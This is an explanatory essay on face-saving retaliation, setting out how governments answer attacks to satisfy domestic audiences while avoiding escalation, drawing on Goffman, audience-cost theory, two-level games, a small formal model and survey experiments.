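# Face-Saving Retaliation Before Domestic and Foreign Audiences

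## What face-saving retaliation is

Face-saving retaliation is a government's attempt to answer an attack in a way that satisfies domestic demand for a response without giving the attacker a reason to strike again. It appeals to leaders who think that doing nothing would ruin them politically and that retaliating with full force would lead to something worse.

Suppose aircraft from a neighbouring country destroy a rocket-fuel plant one night. By morning, crowds have gathered outside the defence ministry, and the newspapers, the governing party and many officers want retaliation. The generals want it too, but they tell the president that the neighbour has more aircraft ready and would probably attack the power stations in a second round. She orders a dozen missiles fired at a radar post on a bare ridge. Six hours before the launch, a third government passes the neighbour a message naming the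 ridge, and the radar crew leaves. That evening, the president tells the country on television that the aggressor has been punished.

The president's country is the retaliating state, because it was struck first in this exchange and is now replying. The neighbour is the first striker, the state that prompted the reply and is its target. Calling the neighbour the first striker does not mean it began the wider conflict, and it may have grievances that go back years. The crowds, the party and the officers belong to the domestic audience, the people at home whose disapproval can hurt a leader. The foreign audience is mainly the first striker, but it also includes the allies, mediators and other rivals who watch the reply.

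The generals fear escalation, in which a conflict becomes more violent, spreads to new areas or involves new kinds of targets. A raid on power stations would count as escalation even if it used fewer bombs than the raid on the fuel plant. A summary of the RAND Corporation study *Dangerous Thresholds* in Small Wars Journal (2008) attributes the pressure to escalate in war to the potential consequences of losing.

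### Three conditions

The president's missiles count as face-saving retaliation because they meet three conditions.

- The reply is a visible act, and the leader presents it as punishment.
- The leader keeps the expected harm below what she could inflict.
- The leader makes an effort to have the first striker see that limit.

The retaliation must be visible because the domestic audience cannot take satisfaction in something it never hears of. The clearest example is an explosion on the other side's territory, but a weapons test might also be enough in some circumstances.

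The condition about harm depends on what the leader could have done instead. If the president had only a dozen missiles and no weapon that could reach a city, her strike on the empty ridge would be a sign of weakness, and the neighbour would learn little from it about her restraint. Outsiders often cannot tell restraint from weakness, and a government that has run short of weapons has a strong incentive to describe its small reply as a choice.

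The last condition requires only an effort, which can fail if a warning arrives late or the first striker takes it for a trick. The definition has to include replies that fail, because otherwise no one could use it to study how often such replies work.

### Face

In ordinary speech, saving face means avoiding embarrassment. The sociologist Erving Goffman defined face more exactly in an essay on "face-work," first published in 1955 and reprinted in *Interaction Ritual* (1967). Each person in an encounter takes what Goffman calls a line, a pattern of words and acts that expresses his view of the situation and of the people in it, including himself. Face is the positive social value he claims for himself through the line others assume he has taken. Because face depends on other people, they can withdraw it. A person can lose face when something comes out about his worth that does not fit his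 line. He saves face by sustaining an impression for others that he has not lost it. On this account, retaliatory missiles can save face by sustaining that impression, even though they do not restore the ruined rocket-fuel plant.

Goffman also adopts the Chinese usage "to give face", which means arranging for someone else to take a better line than they could otherwise have taken. In his account, people usually have a defensive concern for their own face and a protective concern for the face of others, so a person saving his own face has to consider how his action will harm others. The president likewise has to protect both her own face and that of the neighbour's leader. If she had humiliated the neighbour's air force, he would have had crowds outside his own ministry.

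Goffman was writing about people in conversation, and a government has no feelings to hurt, so applying his idea to states needs some care. He remarked in a note that people who represent nations gamble with a face to which many others have attached their feelings. The political scientist Barry O'Neill took the subject much further in *Honor, Symbols, and War*, which uses game theory to analyse honour, face, prestige, insults and apologies between states. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) draws on his book to define face as beliefs about how far others will show deference to an actor. This definition suits states better than Goffman's because it doesn't depend on hurt feelings. If a state takes a blow in silence, its neighbours may expect it to take the next one too, and plan accordingly.

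Dafoe and colleagues also adopt O'Neill's point that a humiliation does much less damage when it is not common knowledge. If each onlooker saw it but does not know whether the others did, the victim can often carry on as before. This is no longer possible once everyone knows that everyone saw it. The president can more easily stay silent about a fire at a remote plant that only the two governments can explain than about a raid reported on the morning news.

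The injury to face can also far exceed the material loss. For his chapter *Apologies*, O'Neill collected 121 incidents from newspaper reports between 1980 and 1995 in which governments or others made, demanded or refused apologies in dealings between states. Many apologies concerned symbolic violations of sovereignty, such as stray military flights. Apologies for raising tariffs or cutting foreign aid were rare, though such acts may have done more harm. The collection includes only cases in which the parties spoke of apologising, so it shows how governments talk when they take offence but is only indirect evidence of why they use force. Still, it fits the invented case, where the crowds would probably have gathered even if the bombs had missed the plant.

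Honour is related to face but can conflict with it. It generally involves being willing to retaliate with force for a wrong, as Dafoe and colleagues note, and also keeping commitments. O'Neill points out that an apology can be the honourable course and still mean losing face, because it admits a fault. Similarly, if the president told her public that she had chosen an empty ridge and warned the enemy first, she would be telling the truth but would lose much of what the strike was supposed to win her.

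### Replies that look similar

A state that retaliates to deter wants the attacker to weigh the damage and decide against another raid. Deterrence means using threats to keep others from changing the status quo, and they have to believe the threats. A bare ridge is a poor target for that purpose. The president may well claim on television that the neighbour will not dare to come back, and her missiles may have some deterrent effect, but a planner who cared mainly about deterrence would have chosen a target the neighbour valued.

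An in-kind reprisal hits the same type of target as the original attack and does up to the same amount of harm, so a state whose fuel plant was bombed bombs a fuel plant in return. If the first raid killed forty people, an equal reply kills about forty, and the government that struck first must then answer to its own public for those deaths. An in-kind reprisal can also be face-saving retaliation when the first raid did little harm.

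Covert revenge, such as an unexplained fire at one of the neighbour's depots, is like face-saving retaliation in that it is meant to keep a conflict small. *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), a study of covert intervention in the Korean War, treats secrecy as a way to create limits in war that can last. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, a discussion among scholars of a book by Austin Carson, gives one reason why a state might intervene covertly, which is that it hopes to hide its role from hawkish publics, who might push for more. Carson writes about intervention in other people's wars, so the parallel with revenge is limited to the mechanism. It still shows why the president cannot rely on covert revenge alone, since her public already knows about the fuel plant and is waiting for a response it can see.

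A leader who makes a threat and does not carry it out may face an audience cost, the political damage at home from backing down. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The Price of Posturing* credits this idea to the political scientist James Fearon. Goffman describes the same problem among individuals. Someone demands that an offender stop, the offender carries on, and everyone sees that the demand was a bluff. The classic responses are to retaliate violently or to withdraw in visible indignation, and he considers both usually damaging to everyone involved. Face-saving retaliation is an attempt to limit that damage with a real strike that lets the leader say she kept her word.

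A state can also try to end a fight by escalating sharply, so that the other side gives up out of fear of what comes next. Strategists call this "escalate to de-escalate". Like the president's strike, it is visible and meant to end the exchange, so the two can look very similar to outside observers. They differ in what each side believes it may lose.

### Chicken and bumper cars

Joshua Tallis (2025), in *Chicken Versus Bumper Cars in Conflict Escalation*, describes that difference with two games. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, both may die. Both know the danger, and the one more willing to risk catastrophe wins. The prizes are large: prestige, control over the tempo of the conflict, and an opponent too frightened to go further. But both sides risk a war that neither can stop.

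In bumper cars, neither player expects significant damage, so at least one of them may feel free to test limits. The prizes are also smaller, a symbolic win and a face-saving way out of the confrontation. Tallis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses in the United States, uses the game to describe what he calls performative strikes. These are real attacks meant to draw an audience and cause little destruction, and their planners often count on the defender's air defences to stop the weapons. The remaining danger depends on whether those defences hold. Clear warning helps, as do slow drones, which can take hours to arrive and so give the defender time to prepare.

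His examples of bumper cars are Iran's drone and missile attack on Israel on 13 April 2024, in which Iran sent the slow drones first, and its June 2025 strike on Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Neither attack killed anyone, and the defender had warning of both. His examples of chicken are the roughly 200 ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel on 1 October 2024 and its salvos during the twelve-day war of June 2025. Those salvos killed more than two dozen civilians, and their targets included a power station and an oil refinery.

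Tallis's sorting relies heavily on results, which also reflect luck and the defenders' skill. The warnings are better evidence of intent, because Iran gave them or allowed for them before anyone knew how the strikes would turn out. Tallis concedes that intent is still an inference. Analysts and politicians were far from unanimous that Iran had designed the two milder strikes to fail, and in his model the attacker knows which game it is playing, but the defender may not. He also allows for a hybrid, "staged chicken", in which the attacker embraces risk in public but privately relies on the other side's interceptors to limit it.

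The president's reply is close to staged chicken, since her speech is a move in one game and her choice of target is a move in the other. But the ridge she struck was empty, so she did not need the neighbour to shoot anything down. Face-saving retaliation therefore includes more than strikes that depend on the other side's interceptors. It is still narrower than performative attack in general, because it must respond to an earlier attack.

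### Two hard cases

Suppose that two soldiers stayed behind to guard the radar post, against orders, and one of the missiles kills them. The president had tried not to harm anyone. Her strike still counts as face-saving retaliation, because the definition's condition about harm concerns what she could reasonably expect at launch. But the strike may now fail to save face without escalation. Tallis describes this danger, in which a weapon gets through and does damage that requires a larger response than the attacker anticipated.

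How plausibly a leader can call the harm from a strike an accident depends on how the strike was meant to stay harmless. If she aims at a town and trusts the neighbour's interceptors, and they stop each missile with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* missiles gets through is 1 − *pⁿ*. With *p* at 99 per cent, that chance is about 11 per cent for a dozen missiles and about 87 per cent for 200. A leader who fires 200 missiles at a town under those odds expects a hit, and she can hardly say afterwards that she kept the expected harm low.

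Goffman distinguishes three kinds of offence against another person's face. An offence can be unwitting, like a gaffe, or malicious. It can also be incidental, an unplanned but sometimes foreseeable by-product of something the offender did anyway. Deaths from a restrained missile strike are generally incidental. The side that struck first may still see them as malicious, and the earlier warning is the president's best evidence against that reading.

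She could also express regret. O'Neill distinguishes regret, the wish that one had not done something, from an apology, which accepts moral blame. After an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, President Reagan sent a note of "deep regret" but did not apologise. Even expressing regret would be awkward for a president who has just announced that the aggressor has been punished.

In the opposite case, she aims the dozen missiles at a crowded barracks without warning, and the neighbour's air defences destroy them all. Nobody is hurt, and the pictures the next morning look much like those of a harmless show. But because she neither kept the expected harm low nor tried to signal a limit, this was a failed attempt at serious punishment, even if she describes it as restraint after learning the result.

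The orders behind real strikes are seldom public, and published accounts of Iran's attack of 1 October 2024 disagree even about the damage. Tallis reports two deaths and tens of millions of dollars in damage to infrastructure, and calls the strike a game of chicken. An opinion piece in Georgetown Security Studies Review says the defences stopped nearly all the missiles and falling debris injured one civilian, and treats the strike as largely symbolic. Even an agreed casualty count would not settle what Iran's leaders expected, for which the choice of target, the hour, the type of weapon and any message sent beforehand are better evidence.

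The neighbour's government may find it convenient to treat the attack on the barracks as a gesture and let the exchange end. Goffman calls it a "working" acceptance when people temporarily go along with a claim they do not really believe.

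## Why leaders answer to two audiences at once

The president in the invented case cannot tailor her strike to each audience, because the crowds at home and the neighbour both see it. Whatever makes the strike more satisfying at home tends to make it harder for the neighbour to ignore. Political scientists have mostly studied her problem as two separate questions. One is why looking weak hurts a leader at home, and the other is how a government deals with a foreign counterpart and its own public at the same time.

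### How a public threat becomes believable

A government that intends to give way has the same reason to threaten war as one that intends to fight, so the other side learns very little from a threat alone. Fearon (1994) argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* that domestic politics can solve this problem. In his model of a crisis, each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation continues. In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev (2012) reduces the argument to five premises.

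- Backing down in a crisis costs a leader something beyond the loss of whatever the two sides were disputing.
- This extra cost rises as the crisis escalates.
- It can rise so far that the leader would rather fight than concede.
- The leader has no other way to coerce the opponent.
- Her attempt at coercion does not make it costlier for the opponent to give way.

If all five hold, a leader who escalates in public can commit herself to fighting. Bluffing then risks war, so leaders who are unwilling to fight tend to stay quiet, and the opponent learns something about the resolve of a leader who escalates. Fearon concluded that publicly known differences in military strength have no direct effect once a crisis has begun, because both governments took them into account before they entered it. From then on, the outcome depends on which leader would lose more by retreating. He suggested that this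 gives democracies an advantage, but Slantchev points out that the model does not connect audience costs to any type of government.

The assumption about the opponent's costs is doubtful in a case like the president's. If she threatens the neighbour on television, his country's newspapers will report it, and he will find it harder to cancel a second raid than if she had threatened him privately. Slantchev accepts that public threats can have this effect and cites work by the political scientist Shuhei Kurizaki that drops the assumption.

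### The trap in promising revenge

The political damage a leader would suffer by backing down from a threat makes the threat believable, but it can also trap her. Suppose, on an invented scale, that letting the raid pass would do the president 3 points of political damage and a war would do 7. She would let it pass. But if she has promised on television that the neighbour will suffer, and breaking her word would add 5 points, letting the raid pass would do 8 points of damage. War becomes the less damaging choice, although nothing about the fuel plant or the neighbour's air force has changed.

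The neighbour's leader may have made promises too. Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that, in Fearon's account, war can follow when both sides lock themselves in before either learns which is more determined.

Face-saving retaliation may offer a way out of the trap, but whether the president's dozen missiles count as keeping her promise depends partly on how she worded it. After Iran's missile attack of 1 October 2024, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had made a big mistake "and it will pay for it", according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. He named neither a target nor a date, so a limited strike could honour his promise. On 26 October, Israeli aircraft hit military installations in Iran but avoided its nuclear and oil facilities. If Netanyahu had promised to destroy Iran's oil industry, the same strike would have looked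 like a retreat.

### One act in two games

The political scientist Robert Putnam used the term "two-level game" for a situation in which a leader has to satisfy both people at home and a foreign government. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes the domestic level as one where groups press the government for policies they favour and politicians seek power by building coalitions among those groups. At the international level, the government tries to satisfy the same groups while limiting the harm from foreign developments.

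Putnam's opening example is economic. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, and President Jimmy Carter agreed to lift controls on American oil prices. Some officials in Schmidt's government had wanted a stimulus for months but could not overcome opposition from the finance ministry and the banks. Schmidt acted reluctant in public, and only his closest advisers suspected that he had "let himself be pushed" into a policy he favoured. Putnam concludes that the governments would probably not have changed course without foreign pressure, and that the pressure worked only because a faction in each country already wanted the change.

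The president's generals are one such faction, because they fear for the power stations. If an ally urges restraint, she can tell the hard-liners in her cabinet that the country would lose the ally's support if it launched a bigger strike. She then gets the small strike she already wanted, and the ally takes some of the blame for its size.

The comparison with Bonn is limited because the leaders there negotiated a package that each openly accepted, whereas a retaliating state usually picks its target alone and learns from the first striker's next move whether the choice was acceptable. But *Diplomacy and domestic politics* covers informal as well as formal ratification, so its idea extends more easily to a missile strike. The president's public informally ratifies her reply by going home, and the neighbour needs similar approval from his own public to leave the missiles unanswered.

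### Who can punish an autocrat

This account can also apply to leaders who do not face elections. In *Autocratic Audience Costs*, Weeks (2008) argues that most authoritarian leaders depend on elites who can remove them. She holds that these elites count as an audience under three conditions. They must be able and willing to act together against the leader. They must think it worse for him to threaten and back down than never to threaten. Foreign governments must also be able to see that he risks removal if he backs down, since otherwise the risk does not make his threats more credible.

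Acting together is difficult because a plotter who moves alone may end up in prison. Weeks compares the situation to the stag hunt, a game in which each hunter does best if everyone hunts the stag but is safer catching rabbits if the others might not turn up. Much therefore depends on who controls the secret police. The Soviet officials who removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first got the KGB to cooperate, and he did not control it closely enough to learn of the plan. Nearly all of them kept their posts afterwards, so they had little reason to protect him. Argentina's military junta removed three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983. Stalin and Saddam Hussein, by contrast, ran the intelligence services themselves and could punish officials before they organised.

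Weeks tested the argument on records of militarised disputes between states and found that democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies in making believable threats. The exceptions included regimes built around one man, where elites cannot easily act together, and unstable governments, where outsiders cannot tell whether a failed threat would remove the leader from power.

If Weeks is right, a dictator who controls his own police can more easily let a raid pass, but foreigners have less reason to believe him when he promises revenge. A junta leader is in the opposite position. Georgetown Security Studies Review infers domestic pressure in Iran from the demonstrators who gathered in Tehran's Palestine Square before and after the missile attack of October 2024, but crowds can gather because people are angry or because the authorities want them to. Weeks's argument suggests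 that judging what Iran's leaders risked by doing nothing also requires knowing whether senior officers and clerics could have acted against them.

### The acceptable range

Putnam uses the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that a country's domestic groups would accept. Before the Falklands War of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but domestic opposition blocked them, and the two win-sets did not overlap. The president may likewise find that no reply is both large enough to satisfy her public and small enough for the neighbour to accept.

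A small model with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. Every quantity in it except *k* is an amount of harm on a single scale.

- *r* is the harm that the reply actually does.
- *x* is the exaggeration, the extra harm that people at home believe it did.
- *D* is the domestic minimum, the least harm that people at home will accept as a proper reply.
- *T* is the first striker's tolerance, the most harm it will leave unanswered.
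- *k* is the share of the exaggeration that the first striker also believes or feels bound to answer.

People at home think the reply did *r* + *x*, which has to be at least *D*. The first striker reckons with *r* + *kx*, which must not exceed *T*. A reply therefore works if

*D* − *x* ≤ *r* ≤ *T* − *kx*.

The values of *r* that meet both conditions form the acceptable range. Suppose the president's public demands 6 and the neighbour will tolerate 4.

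| Exaggeration believed at home (*x*) | Share that counts abroad (*k*) | Least harm the public accepts | Most harm the neighbour tolerates | Replies that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 6 | 4 | none |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 to 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | none |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 |

If the leader doesn't exaggerate, no reply satisfies both audiences. If her public believes that the strike did 3 more than it did, and the neighbour ignores the claim, any reply from 3 to 4 will work. If the neighbour also counts half of the exaggeration, there is again no reply that works.

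The neighbouring leader may feel bound to respond to a claim he knows is false. If the president announces that she has killed forty soldiers at the radar post, his generals can tell him that it was empty. But if his own public believes her, he may still have to retaliate as if the soldiers had died.

Exaggeration closes the gap between *D* and *T* only to the extent that the first striker can disregard it. The range contains at least one reply if (1 − *k*)*x* ≥ *D* − *T*, provided that *kx* is no larger than *T*, since a strike cannot do less than no harm. With *k* at 0.5, the president needs an exaggeration of at least 4, and she has to pair it with a smaller strike. If *k* is above two-thirds, no exaggeration helps. Even in the best case for her, where the missiles do no harm and her public believes they did 6, the neighbour reckons with 6*k*, which exceeds his tolerance of 4.

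In the model, a president's promise of revenge raises *D*, the amount of retaliation her public demands. If *D* is 6 and her own speech added 2 of that, then *D* would have been 4 without the speech, and a reply of exactly 4 would have worked without exaggeration.

What people can find out limits *x*. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, traces audience costs to citizens' ability to punish a leader for a policy they would reject if they knew as much about it as she does. They learn about the policy from the opposition, which has its own motives, and from media that may be unreliable or biased. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, find that a free press can strongly increase audience costs. A free press may therefore limit a president in two ways, because reporters remember her promise and can check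 what happened at the ridge.

The model treats *D* and *T* as known, but leaders have to guess them and may guess wrong. It also measures all harm on a single scale, although hitting a shrine and hitting a warehouse are different kinds of harm. It covers only one round, and *D* may be higher in the next.

### Do leaders really pay for empty threats?

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. One reason is that leaders seldom make threats that bind them. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, found no threat that committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences" and left themselves ways out. They could say that the opponent's act was not the kind they had meant, that a minor measure had already carried out the threat, or that the real response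 would come later by other means. Face-saving retaliation relies on some of the same devices, so this evidence suggests a leader who wants a small reply can often find a way to justify it.

Snyder and Borghard also argue that people care more about what a policy achieves than about whether a leader's words match her deeds. They found no case in which a public that opposed fighting punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. They consider the Suez crisis of 1956 the clearest case of an ultimatum combined with a show of force, and they classify the side that made the threat as having backed down without punishment at home. Survey experiments by Michael Tomz found that people disapprove of leaders who make empty threats, but Snyder and Borghard doubt that ordinary news coverage makes the inconsistency as obvious as the experiments did.

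The historian Marc Trachtenberg published a similar critique in 2012. As Slantchev summarises it, democratic leaders avoid statements that could bind them, opponents ignore such statements, and other factors better explain how crises end. Slantchev agrees that other factors better explain the outcome of many crises. But he replies that leaders would have no reason to avoid binding statements unless the statements really did bind them, in which case opponents would be foolish to ignore them. He also finds evidence for audience costs in Trachtenberg's own cases. During the Second Moroccan Crisis of 1911, for instance, the German foreign secretary Kiderlen made threats that aroused nationalist feeling at home, and his government suffered heavy political damage when it then accepted what people saw as a humiliating defeat.

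Slantchev argues persuasively that Trachtenberg's argument presupposes audience costs, but less persuasively that it contradicts itself, since a leader can face real costs at home that a foreign opponent doesn't see. Snyder and Borghard cite psychological research which found that people tend to think an opponent is more united than it is, and to explain its actions by its character rather than by the pressures on it. A leader whose opponent thinks this way is bound by her promise even though it doesn't frighten the opponent.

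Defenders of the theory also reply that leaders who expect severe punishment for an empty threat avoid making one, so the most severe punishments may rarely appear in the historical record. Snyder and Borghard answer that the mechanism works only if leaders run some risk of punishment, and that leaders sometimes abandon their threats, with consequences that historians can observe. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share the critics' ambivalence about the theory but are not convinced by their evidence. They think tracing decisions through historical cases is a much less effective way to test the theory than the critics believe.

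Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco fitted a statistical model of repeated crises to monthly records of disputes from 1993 to 2007 and estimated an audience cost for each country. In the model, raising a country's audience cost would make it stand firm more often in 78 per cent of the pairings they examined, and would make its opponent concede more often in 75 per cent. They inferred these costs from which side backed down first and did not observe anyone being punished, so their results cannot show whether voters or generals impose them.

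The critics' objections weaken Fearon's general theory more than they weaken its application to a state that has just been raided. Snyder and Borghard accept that people care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat. They quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who observed that someone who declines a public invitation to play chicken has already played. The raid on the fuel plant was such an invitation, and it would have brought out the crowds even if the president had said nothing. In the few cases where Snyder and Borghard did find audience costs, the public already favoured a hard line. Most of *D* therefore probably comes from the raid, and the president's promise adds to it.

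### Promises compared with costly spending

A leader can also show determination by giving up something she will not get back. In *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) compare this method, which they call burning money, with creating audience costs. In their model, a defender holds something a challenger wants. The challenger does not know whether the defender is resolved, meaning it would fight to keep the prize, or unresolved. The defender sends a signal, the challenger decides whether to attack, and the defender, if attacked, fights or gives way. The defender loses burned money whatever happens next, but incurs an audience cost only if it backs down after an attack.

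Let μ be the probability the challenger assigns to the defender fighting, *p* the defender's chance of winning a war, *c* the challenger's cost of war and *v* the prize's value to the challenger. The challenger expects μ[(1 − *p*)*v* − *c*] + (1 − μ)*v* from attacking and nothing from staying away, so it attacks if *v* is greater than μ*c*/(1 − μ*p*). This threshold rises with μ, so the prize must be worth more to a challenger that thinks resistance more likely.

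One of the paper's examples shows how the two methods can lead to different amounts of war. The defender is equally likely to be resolved, valuing the prize at 3, or unresolved, valuing it at 0.8. The defender wins a war with probability 0.6, and war costs the defender 1.5 and the challenger 0.4. A resolved defender therefore expects 0.3 from fighting and an unresolved one expects −1.02, while either type gets zero from giving way. The prize's value to the challenger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.5. A challenger that is certain of resistance attacks only if it values the prize above 1, which happens a third of the time.

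If defenders burn money, a resolved one spends about 0.53, just enough to keep an unresolved one from copying it. The unresolved defender gives up the prize without a fight. War occurs only when a resolved defender meets a challenger that nothing would deter, which has a probability of one-sixth.

If defenders can create an audience cost above 1.02, an unresolved defender can make retreat worse for itself than war. It does so because the commitment deters two-thirds of challengers, and keeping the prize that often is worth the risk of war. Resolved and unresolved defenders then both fight when attacked, and the probability of war doubles to about 33 per cent.

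A smaller audience cost also leads to more war than burning money, for a different reason. If the cost cannot exceed 0.6, an unresolved defender sometimes bluffs. Challengers know this and attack more often, and some of them attack a defender who is not bluffing. The probability of war is then about 29 per cent.

Large audience costs do not always make war more likely than burning money does. If determined challengers are common enough, an unresolved defender gains too little from committing itself and stays quiet, and war is equally likely under both methods. But the defender always does better on average with large audience costs than by burning money, even where they make war more likely, so a leader may have a sound reason to make a promise that is bad for everyone else.

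The estimates by Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco look more hopeful. In two-thirds of their pairings, higher audience costs would make disputes less likely in the long run, mainly because other countries would avoid starting them. Both results can hold because Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco compare higher audience costs with lower ones, while Sawada and colleagues compare audience costs with a different way of signalling.

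*Designing Signals for Deterrence* models a state that has not yet been attacked, but a state retaliating after a first strike still has to worry about the next one. The president's televised promise creates an audience cost, and her dozen missiles are, in part, money burned. On this reasoning, a strike cheap enough for any government to afford reveals little about her willingness to fight. The model does not determine how large the strike should be, however, because its costly signals don't harm the challenger and it includes no domestic demand for revenge.

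Sawada and colleagues also propose a cheaper way to signal. Before it knows how much it will care about a particular dispute, a state could commit to a rule that sets which costly action it will take in each case. It could do this by law or through automated systems, which might use up ammunition without hurting anyone. The actions would then only have to be distinguishable, so the smallest would be enough. When the state is more likely than not to be resolved, the best rule reverses the usual meaning, so that only an unresolved state takes the costly action. Doing nothing might then reassure an ally who knew the rule, but it would not satisfy the crowds outside the president's defence ministry, who want to see missiles.

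## What publics accept as retaliation

The acceptable range depends on *D*, the least harm that people at home will accept as a proper reply. Measuring *D* as harm assumes that they want the other side hurt, but they may not. Some of the people outside the president's defence ministry may mainly want her to keep a promise, and others may be satisfied once they have seen missiles launched, so they could judge the same reply differently.

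| What the president does | A citizen who wants the neighbour hurt | A citizen who wants her to keep her word | A citizen who wants to see something done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises punishment, then hits an empty ridge | Dissatisfied, unless he believes people died there | Satisfied, if her wording allows it | Satisfied |
| Promises nothing, then has agents secretly kill forty soldiers | Satisfied, if he ever finds out | No complaint | Dissatisfied |
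| Promises to bomb an airfield, then imposes sanctions | Depends on how much the sanctions hurt | Dissatisfied | Probably satisfied |

Political scientists try to tell such motives apart with survey experiments. They write several versions of a vignette, a short fictional story, and randomly assign one to each respondent. If two versions differ in only one detail, any difference in approval between the two groups comes from that detail, apart from sampling error. Most of this research examines leaders who threaten force and back down. Only a few studies begin, as the president's case does, with a state that has already been hit.

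### Broken threats

Tomz (2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. He told 1,127 American adults about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the US president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, he threatens to drive the invaders back and then sends no troops. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, and the penalty grew the more he had escalated before backing down.

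A penalty of 16 points would push a president into war only if going to war lowered his approval by less than that. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, object that Tomz did not make this comparison. They ran two large experiments on representative samples and measured approval of the president at every outcome of a crisis, including war. They also examined how cues from the political parties changed people's reactions.

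Tomz's comparison has another difficulty. The president who made the empty threat did two things that the other president did not. He broke his word, but he also threatened a war that many Americans may not have wanted. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separate the punishment for inconsistency from what they call a belligerence cost, the punishment for threatening force in the first place. They do this with a further case, in which the president makes the threat and carries it out. Let *S* be his approval if he stays out, *F* if he threatens and fights, and *E* if he threatens and does nothing. Then

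*S* − *E* = (*S* − *F*) + (*F* − *E*).

The whole audience cost, *S* − *E*, is the sum of the belligerence cost, *S* − *F*, and the inconsistency cost, *F* − *E*. In an invented example where *S* is 60 per cent, *F* is 52 and *E* is 44, half of the 16-point penalty would be unrelated to the broken threat. Kertzer and Brutger conclude that the usual experiments may overstate how much people care about inconsistency. The balance also depends on the leader's supporters, since hawks mostly object to the leader not carrying out the threat, while doves object to the threat itself.

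The subtraction is imperfect because *F* also reflects what people think of the war that follows, but it matters a good deal for face-saving retaliation. A president with a dovish following could lose support by promising revenge, and then gain nothing by keeping the promise. A president with a hawkish following needs to keep her promise, and a small strike might be enough if the hawks accept it as what she promised.

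A third reading of the same evidence is that people judge the leader's competence. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What Is the Mechanism Underlying Audience Costs?*, argue that the earlier vignettes mixed up different reasons for disapproval. Someone who reads about an empty threat may disapprove because they think it damaged the country's reputation, or because they think a capable president would have avoided the situation. A Duck of Minerva blog post on the research, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), reports that people care more about a leader's apparent competence than about how the leader manages the nation's reputation, and that earlier work overestimates audience costs.

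If that is right, a deliberately weak strike could make a country look incompetent, a risk largely separate from any loss of honour. When a dozen missiles hit nothing of value, people may blame bad intelligence or bad engineering. The president could hardly explain that the strike was meant to be weak without giving up the credit for it.

People also mind when leaders break promises of peace. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) compared presidents who threaten to intervene and then stay out with presidents who promise to stay out and then go in. Both lost significant support, but those who abandoned a threat lost more. A leader who has announced that an exchange is over would therefore lose some support by reopening it, but probably less than she would by abandoning a threat. That smaller penalty makes her announcement less reassuring to the first striker.

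### What Chinese respondents would excuse

Studies in China have looked more closely at what a leader can say to make restraint acceptable. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two experiments on how citizens rate their government's handling of territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events, which they might have feelings about.

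People disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force. They approved of bluster, Weiss and Dafoe's term for vague threats that the government doesn't act on. Approval also rose when the government justified present restraint by pointing to future success, or when it recalled a shared history of injustice at foreign hands.

If the same holds elsewhere, a vague promise like Netanyahu's may win approval by itself while also leaving room for a small strike. The finding also counts against any claim that the public simply wants the enemy hurt, because bluster hurts no one. But respondents were rating the handling of territorial and maritime disputes, and words may satisfy people less after a deadly raid.

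Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, started from a leader who wants to make concessions in a crisis but fears public opinion. In 2015 they put a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan to respondents in China and varied the leaders' justification. Four justifications seemed to reduce the public's bellicosity:

- threatening economic sanctions in place of force
- invoking China's peaceful identity
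- accepting mediation by the United Nations
- stressing what a war would cost the economy

Of these, sanctions are the closest to a face-saving reply, since the leader swaps one punishment for another and still appears to act. The other three offer no punishment, which suggests that at least some people want a respectable reason for restraint more than they want damage. But all of this concerns a government looking for a way to concede, and in the story Japan had not recently bombed a Chinese factory.

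Quek and Johnston also found that American military threats could backfire by making the Chinese public more hostile and so preventing de-escalation. In the president's case, the neighbour might announce that any reply will bring a second raid. He would mean to deter retaliation, but he might raise *D* instead, because the president would now have to show that she was not afraid, even with a strike she had planned as a gesture.

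Chinese leaders may also break a commitment by pledging restraint and then escalating. *Audience Cost for Conflict Escalation after Pledging Restraint* (2025), a paper for a British International Studies Association conference, calls the resulting disapproval a Type II audience cost, and the familiar cost of an unfulfilled threat Type I. Its experiment gives Chinese respondents eight versions of a territorial dispute, which vary the government's first commitment, its later action and its excuse. The government excuses an unfulfilled threat by saying that it put broader interests first or avoided a strategic trap. It excuses a broken pledge of restraint by saying that foreign powers had become entangled in the dispute or that the other side had betrayed China's trust.

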